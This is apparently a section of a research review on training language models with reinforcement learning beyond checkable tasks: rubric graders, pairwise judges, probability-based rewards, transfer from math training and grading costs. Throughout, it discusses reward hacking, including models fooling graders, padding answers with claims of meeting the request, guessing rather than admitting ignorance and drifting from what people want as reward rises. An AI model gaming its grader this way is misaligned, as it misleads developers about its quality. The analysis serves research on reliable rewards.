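All four setups were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no difference between them. A model in training would probably still find the weaknesses. Even with every precaution, nearly a fifth of the attempts to fool the grader succeeded.

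The method also sets a response's whole reward to 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only half meets two of them. Under this rule, the warfarin answer that only refers the user to a pharmacist would score 0 instead of 0.58. The answer recommending aspirin would keep its 0.50 unless the rubric's writer had also made avoiding aspirin essential.

Developers could apply the same rule to invented facts and give no credit to any answer that contains a serious one. But the grader would then have to check whether each statement is true, which few of the criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics required. The rule would also make rewards sparse again. If only one answer in ten avoided a serious error, all the responses in a group of eight would score 0 about 43% of the time. The model would therefore learn least from the prompts on which it makes the most errors.

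Averaged over fifteen benchmarks, the model scored 73.5 before training. With three different training sets, ordinary answer checking raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and robust rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, an advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points. The researchers chose the best saved version of each model using the same fifteen benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. Most of the benchmark tasks have definite answers, and a program could check 61% of the criteria in the data for training the grader. The results therefore support robust rubrics for partly checkable work but are only weak evidence about tact or style.

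### Choosing the better of two answers

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that for creative writing, comparing two texts gives a more reliable signal than scoring one. They point out that models trained on a reward model's single-number scores often add long explanations of how well a text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't.

They replaced the number with a generative reward model, a language model that reads two texts, writes principles suited to the task, criticises both texts and then scores each from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 10,000 clear cases, filtered from about 200,000 recorded preferences, 30,000 of which were about writing.

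The judge can be trained with an exact check. It scores two texts, gaining 1 point if it gives the higher score to the one recorded as preferred and losing 1 point if it doesn't. A program can make that comparison, so the researchers could train the judge by the same method that works for mathematics, even though they had no exact check for whether a story is good. The quality of the recorded choices still limits how good the judge can be.

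Judges are also biased by the order of the texts they compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the example judgements used to start the training, scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders, and adjusted the later training to reduce the bias further.

The writing model is trained by having it write several texts for each prompt and picking one at random as the reference. Every text that beats the reference gets +1 and every other text gets −1. With eight stories and the third-best as the reference, two stories get +1 and six get −1. If the seventh-best is the reference, six stories get +1, including some that may be mediocre. This noise should largely cancel over many prompts. A more basic limit is that a story gets +1 for beating another attempt by the same model, so stories can still get +1 when all eight are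 bad. Comparing pairs also doesn't reward variety.

Jia and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter base model trained this way improved steadily at writing and resisted reward hacking better than one trained with a single-number reward model. But their progress curves show another reward model's scores, so they are weak evidence that people would prefer the result.

A year later, many of the same researchers argued in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) against training the judge at all. They write that a trained judge picks up shortcuts from its data, loses some of its general ability to evaluate, and relies on principles that nobody can inspect or edit. They instead use an ordinary language model as the judge and guide it with a meta-rubric, a written document that explains how to write rubrics.

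For each pair of answers, the judge lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria about them, and marks each criterion from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). The reward is the weighted average of these marks. Suppose the judge compares the aspirin answer with the one that suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. It might write criteria for the safety of the suggested drug (weight 5), the next step for the user (weight 3) and clarity (weight 1), and mark them −2, −2 and 0. The aspirin answer would score (−10 − 6 + 0) ÷ 9, or about −1.8.

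This addresses the problem of incomplete rubrics most directly. The judge writes the criteria after it has seen the answers, so nobody has to foresee that a model might recommend aspirin. In the paper's own tests on RewardBench v2, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the full method was right 90.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 86.2% when the judge wrote its rubric from the question alone, and to 86.1% when it scored answers one at a time.

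The gains were smaller when the researchers used the judgements to train a model:

| Test | Single-number reward model | Rubric, one answer at a time | Rubric, comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
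| Chinese SimpleQA (factual recall) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

JudgeMark-v2 accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement in the average. The score on EQ-Bench, the test closest to tact, fell by a point. Factual recall held steady when the judge compared pairs, which is encouraging after Scale AI's result, but it was tested with short questions, which can't measure whether long answers contain many errors. Nobody has measured how quickly a model learns to exploit a judge that writes its own criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for fixed rubrics. Such a judge could be harder to exploit because its criteria keep changing, or easier because a persuasive answer might influence the criteria it writes.

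### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer likely

Some questions have a known answer, but a program can't check responses by matching them against it because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. For example, "the plant bends towards light" and "it grows in the direction of the sun" may both be right. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *RLPR* by using the model's own probabilities. They argue that after good reasoning, the model should assign a high probability to the known answer, even if it would have phrased it differently.

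The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. A program swaps the model's answer for the reference answer and records the probability that the model gives to each token of it. The reward is

reward = average probability of the reference's tokens after the reasoning − the same average without any reasoning

with anything below 0 counted as 0. If the average is 0.85 after the reasoning and 0.60 without it, the reward is 0.25. Subtracting the second figure stops the model from earning credit for answers that were already easy to predict.

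Averaging the probabilities matters because one unexpected word can sharply lower their product. Suppose that a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The cube root of the product, which adjusts for length, is 0.18 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, although the probabilities differ by only 0.04 on one token. The plain averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

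Yu, Ji and colleagues trained several models on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy on seven tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge was:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.9% |
| Program that matches answers | 52.6% |
| Separate language model trained to check answers | 52.0% |
| VeriFree | 49.4% |
| RLPR | 53.6% |

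RLPR leads the matching program by only a point here, but it led by nearly four points on a Llama model (42.3% against 38.5%). *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces VeriFree, which also scores reasoning by the likelihood of a reference answer, and reports that it matches or often beats training with a verifier. The VeriFree result in the table doesn't support that claim, but it comes from a competitor's attempt to reproduce the method.

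The VeriFree paper also found that one reference answer gives enough of a learning signal even when several answers are valid. That is plausible for different ways of stating the same fact, but much less likely for a story or a letter of condolence, where two excellent versions may have hardly a phrase in common. With long references, the reward would probably mostly measure fluent continuation, because a model that has seen the first half of a paragraph can predict much of the rest whatever its reasoning was. These methods therefore suit questions with a short, known answer, like those in all seven of RLPR's tests. Yu, Ji and colleagues still needed language models to mark some of the tests, because the marking programs made mistakes on free-form answers.

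The reward also keeps the usual incentive to guess, because reasoning that ends in "I don't know" is unlikely to make the reference more probable and so usually earns 0.

RLPR's reward may also encourage overconfidence. Suppose the evidence makes A the right answer with 60% probability and B with 40%, and each answer is a single token. Before any reasoning, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Reasoning that moves the model to 0.6 and 0.4 earns 0.1 when A is right and nothing when B is right, an average of 0.06. Reasoning that makes it certain of A earns 0.5 when A is right and nothing when B is right, an average of 0.30. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability would favour the odds the evidence supports, but it would heavily penalise unlikely words. RLPR's tests measure only accuracy, so they would not reveal a loss of calibration.

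### What people still supply

The amount of human work varies widely between these methods:

| Method | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Rubric distilled from experts (Bansal and colleagues) | About 100 graded examples with explanations, and known answers for the automatic half of the reward |
| Robust rubrics (Yu, Wang and colleagues) | A known answer for each image question; language models write the rubrics |
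| Trained judge (*Writing-Zero*) | About 200,000 recorded preferences |
| Judge guided by a meta-rubric (*Open Rubric System*) | A starting set of principles, about 2,000 labelled pairs, and expert review when adapting it to a new field |
| Probability of a known answer (*RLPR*) | A reference answer for each of about 77,000 questions |

The shorter lists are possible because a large language model does most of the judging, so people shift from producing labels to checking the model's judgments. Scale AI's researchers needed about 3,200 expert decisions in each field just to find out how far they could trust their graders.

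Human input is hardest to reduce where people disagree. Two thousand labelled pairs can teach a system which preferences to follow, but someone still has to decide whose preferences to include. When a judgement takes years to prove right or wrong, people can't supply the missing check. Nutritionists could write a rubric for a new diet today, but they would be rewarding the model for agreeing with their forecasts.

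## How far can reinforcement learning scale beyond checkable tasks?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on mathematics and code improved some other skills, but it helped conversation much less than training with a reward for conversation did, and its effect depended on the model. Broader gains therefore require grading open-ended work directly. Language models can do this affordably, but a grader can reward only the improvements it recognises, and some decisions take years to prove right or wrong.

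### What mathematics training does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning with an answer check. Two others learned to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model, written with its thinking mode on for one copy and off for the other. The table gives scores on four tests outside mathematics.

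| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Average | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

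Reinforcement learning damaged none of these skills, while imitation damaged all of them. But CoQA accounts for about 60% of the average gain, and the base model's score of 10 on it suggests the model struggled to answer in the expected form. All four tests are also scored with stored answers or fixed rules, so they don't measure skills like prose or tact. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.

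Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' set. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The Gemma model had already received assistant training, so it may have had more skills to lose. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether that explains the difference.

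Cheng and colleagues explain such results by treating a response as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution. In an idealised version of their model, training leaves only the strategies that earned reward on the most similar training problems, and keeps their relative odds as they were. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy for a new prompt becomes

original probability of strategies both rewarded and suitable ÷ original probability of all rewarded strategies

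Suppose a user wants help replying to a friend who has lost a job. Before mathematics training, the model offers a step-by-step plan 50% of the time, starts with sympathy 30% of the time and lists options 20% of the time. Only sympathy is suitable. If the training leaves only plans and lists, the chance of a suitable reply falls from 30% to zero. If it happens to leave only plans and sympathy, in the same proportions as before, the chance rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%.

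The model relies on the strong assumption that training doesn't change how well the new task's strategies are carried out. Its account of strategies has some support. On 240 questions with sixteen responses each, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after training, down from 3.24 before.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the most informative experiment on transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per stage, changing only the kind of prompt and what scored the responses. A verifier checked final answers, while a reward model scored whole responses without seeing the correct answer. Another language model judged responses on the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

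| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat with reward model, then many fields with verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

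Training on mathematics alone made the model much better at conversation, though its AlpacaEval gain was less than half the gain from chat training. Some of this improvement probably came from a base model learning to give complete, orderly answers. More checkable data doesn't seem to increase the gain. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

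The run that trained on chat and then on mathematics is closer to the situation of a finished assistant. Its AlpacaEval score fell by nine points in the second stage, which trained against a verifier. Its Arena-Hard score didn't fall, but that test may be less sensitive to such a loss, since Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) note in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that the later version of Arena-Hard contains a lot of mathematics and coding. When the second stage used questions from many fields, the AlpacaEval loss was under a point, so narrow training data may have done more harm than the verifier.

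These are single runs on a small model, and a drift penalty, which the researchers didn't use, might have reduced the loss. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked chat training well above verifier training, but the researchers didn't use it to rescore the two-stage runs.

Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can slightly weaken some skills even without a verifier. They had models reason before answering everyday requests and used a reward model to score the answers. Conversation scores rose substantially, and creative writing usually improved a little compared with matching models that didn't reason. But the models got worse at following precise instructions, a skill that a program can check. Scores on IFBench, which tests this skill, fell by about two points during reinforcement learning in all four main runs that started from finished assistants.

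### What grading costs

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run at Scale AI allows a rough estimate. It used 12,519 prompts, passed over them five times and sampled sixteen answers to each prompt every time, which makes about a million answers. A sample of 500 prompts had about 26 criteria each, so if that is typical,

verdicts = 12,519 × 5 × 16 × 26 ≈ 26 million

One grader call marked all the criteria for an answer, so the run needed about one million calls, or nearly eight a second over a day and a half. Grading each criterion in a separate call would have taken 26 times as many calls, and in a medical test, doing so changed the graders' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

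The counts in the next table come from that run, but the unit prices are round-number assumptions, so only the rough proportions matter.

| What has to be paid for | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A short unit test for each of a million answers | One second of processor time, at 5 cents an hour | About $14 |
| A long software test suite for each answer | Five minutes of processor time, at 5 cents an hour | About $4,200 |
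| One grader call for each answer | 1 cent | About $10,000 |
| One grader call for each criterion | 0.2 cents | About $52,000 |
| Experts writing all 325,000 criteria | One minute each, at $100 an hour | About $540,000 |

Matching a number against an answer key costs almost nothing. A grader call costs hundreds of times as much as a short unit test, but a long software test can cost about 40% as much as a grader call. The training run used 16 GPUs for a day and a half, which comes to about $1,150 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, so the grader could easily cost more than the training.

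Developers can limit the computing time that a reward model adds to training by using a small one. In Yin, Fu and colleagues' experiment, a run took between 2.6 and 3.4 hours on eight graphics processors whichever reward it used, so a small reward model added little time.

Expert time is the largest expense, but one rubric can be reused across many questions. Bansal and colleagues distilled a rubric from about 100 expert-graded examples and applied it to about 79,000 training questions. At ten minutes per example, the grading would have taken about 17 hours. A shared rubric suits a narrow task such as rewriting search queries. Medical advice needs criteria for each prompt, because a shared rubric could not cover details such as the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Mahmoud and colleagues took their criteria from a collection generated by language models, which avoids paying experts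 but does without their knowledge.

A large company could therefore probably afford more grader calls. But the grades may become less useful as training continues, because fixed rubrics can miss new kinds of behaviour that the model develops.

### When the model outgrows its grader

A grader doesn't have to be as capable as the model it trains, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The trained model scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, about the same as with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, though its AlpacaEval score was seven points lower. A bigger grader isn't necessarily better, either. Among the graders Mahmoud and colleagues tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria when marking answers from a 7-billion-parameter model.

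Reinforcement learning stops improving answers when the grader can't detect the remaining differences in quality. If a grader approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the gap of 0.6 pushes the model strongly towards good answers. Once the model is more capable than the grader, its mistakes may be subtle enough that the grader approves 60% of good and bad answers alike, and the push towards better answers disappears. If the grader approves 65% of polished mistakes and only 55% of unfamiliar but correct answers, more training makes the model worse. The reward would still keep rising, as it did under Scale AI's weak grader.

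For now, human disagreement partly limits how well graders can score. Mahmoud and colleagues' best graders scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with experts, which is within the range of agreement between human raters on two professional benchmarks. A grader could hardly do much better on that measure, because the labels are uncertain. Improving graders further would then require better evidence, for instance by letting them look up sources or run calculations, which raises the price of each call.

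### Decisions whose results take years

Delayed rewards are a separate problem that a more capable grader doesn't solve. Scale AI's run had about 475 training steps. If the reward for each step took a year to arrive, the run would last about 475 years.

Developers could train models on past decisions whose results are known. But a record shows only what followed from the option somebody chose, not from the alternatives the model might suggest, and the model may have read about the outcome during pretraining. Luck also adds noise. Suppose that good judgement raises the chance that a business decision succeeds from 50% to 55%. By the usual standards of a statistical trial, telling good judgement from ordinary judgement would take about 1,560 results from each. Mathematics gives a much clearer signal, because sound reasoning improves the chance of a right answer far more.

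When a plan's results take years to appear, training can instead reward plans that look sensible to experts or a grader today. The model can then learn its judges' mistakes, and nobody will find out until the results come in.

### The case that it already works

The best-known reason for optimism came in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI reasoning model reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, solving five of the six for 35 of 42 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked under the contest's time limits without tools or internet access, and three former olympiad winners independently graded its proofs.

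OpenAI's answers at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were multi-page proofs that are hard to verify, Alexander Wei of OpenAI stressed in an announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that new techniques "make LLMs a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks", in a statement Willison quoted, and added that the model wasn't specific to the olympiad. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said the training included "very little IMO-specific work", The Decoder (2025) reported. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team described its approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning without formal verification tools, which are programs that check a proof line by line. The team wanted a model that could evaluate ambiguity and nuance, according to Scientific American.

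These statements covered the score, the exam conditions and the graders, but not how OpenAI scored proofs during training. OpenAI arranged its own grading, and nobody had independently confirmed the result when it was announced.

The result still supports the claim that reinforcement learning can handle tasks that take experts hours to check. It is much weaker evidence that it can handle tasks without a definite answer. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, so with enough time they can settle almost any dispute about one, which isn't true of disputes about prose. Admitting failure is a skill that the usual reward discourages, but the model did admit that it couldn't solve the sixth problem.

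Yin, Fu and colleagues found that chat training with a reward model raised their model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5 to 82.3, close to the 82.9 achieved by training on mathematics with a verifier. They suggest that a strong reward model may already capture some aspects of correctness. If so, one broad reward could improve many skills that nobody has specified.

### The case for doubt

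Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. As Karpathy also complained, a long response gets only one score, which contains little information. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, when the model passes half the time, and about 0.47 bits when it passes a tenth of the time. A rubric with 26 yes-or-no criteria could carry up to 26 bits, so graded rewards might ease this problem. However, the standard recipe adds the verdicts into one number, which loses most of the extra information.

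Ord also argues that each further gain requires a very large increase in computing power. Cheng and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect this. They derive approximations in which performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used:

score ≈ a + b × log(computing)

so every doubling adds the same number of points and costs twice as much as the last one. A related S-shaped curve flattens near the top.

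Yin, Fu and colleagues' chat runs fit this pattern so far. AlpacaEval scores were 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2 after 15, 30 and 60 training iterations, so the two doublings added 12 and 15 points. The gains show no sign of levelling off at this small scale, but the longer runs also used more prompts, so the gains may not come from computing alone. Cheng and colleagues found that their fitted curves predicted later training better for some training data and tests than for others, so neither optimists nor sceptics can extend such a curve very far with confidence.

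Ord's objection is about the cost of progress, and it applies to mathematics as much as to prose. Mahmoud and colleagues' results raise a different doubt, because their model moved further from what people wanted as its reward increased. This seems the more serious problem for open-ended work, because a company can pay for more training, but that doesn't help if the grader rewards the wrong thing.

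### What the three readings predict

On the strict reading, adding rewards for conversation should not prevent losses while a verifier keeps training the model on mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues came close to testing this by training on both together, using a verifier for the mathematics half and a reward model for the chat half. MATH500 rose to 81.0, the best score of any single-stage run, and AlpacaEval to 46.5, far above the 29.9 from mathematics alone. When the reward model scored both halves, AlpacaEval reached 54.0, so using the verifier seems to have lowered the chat score. But the researchers had divided the chat rewards by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and a different weighting might have narrowed the gap.

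On the default reading, reinforcement learning will expand one grader at a time, and models will get worse at any skill developers stop rewarding. The nine-point AlpacaEval loss after mathematics training fits this. The much smaller loss after training on questions from many fields fits less well, because that run didn't reward conversation either.

The transitional reading can explain that smaller loss as the benefit of a more varied recipe. It also predicts that broad training will improve skills nobody grades, as happened when coding improved after chat training. The two readings differ most over judgement about distant outcomes. Under the default reading, that skill will stay weak until someone can score it in time to train on it, while under the transitional reading it could improve as a by-product. However, a program or a grader could score every skill in these experiments within minutes.
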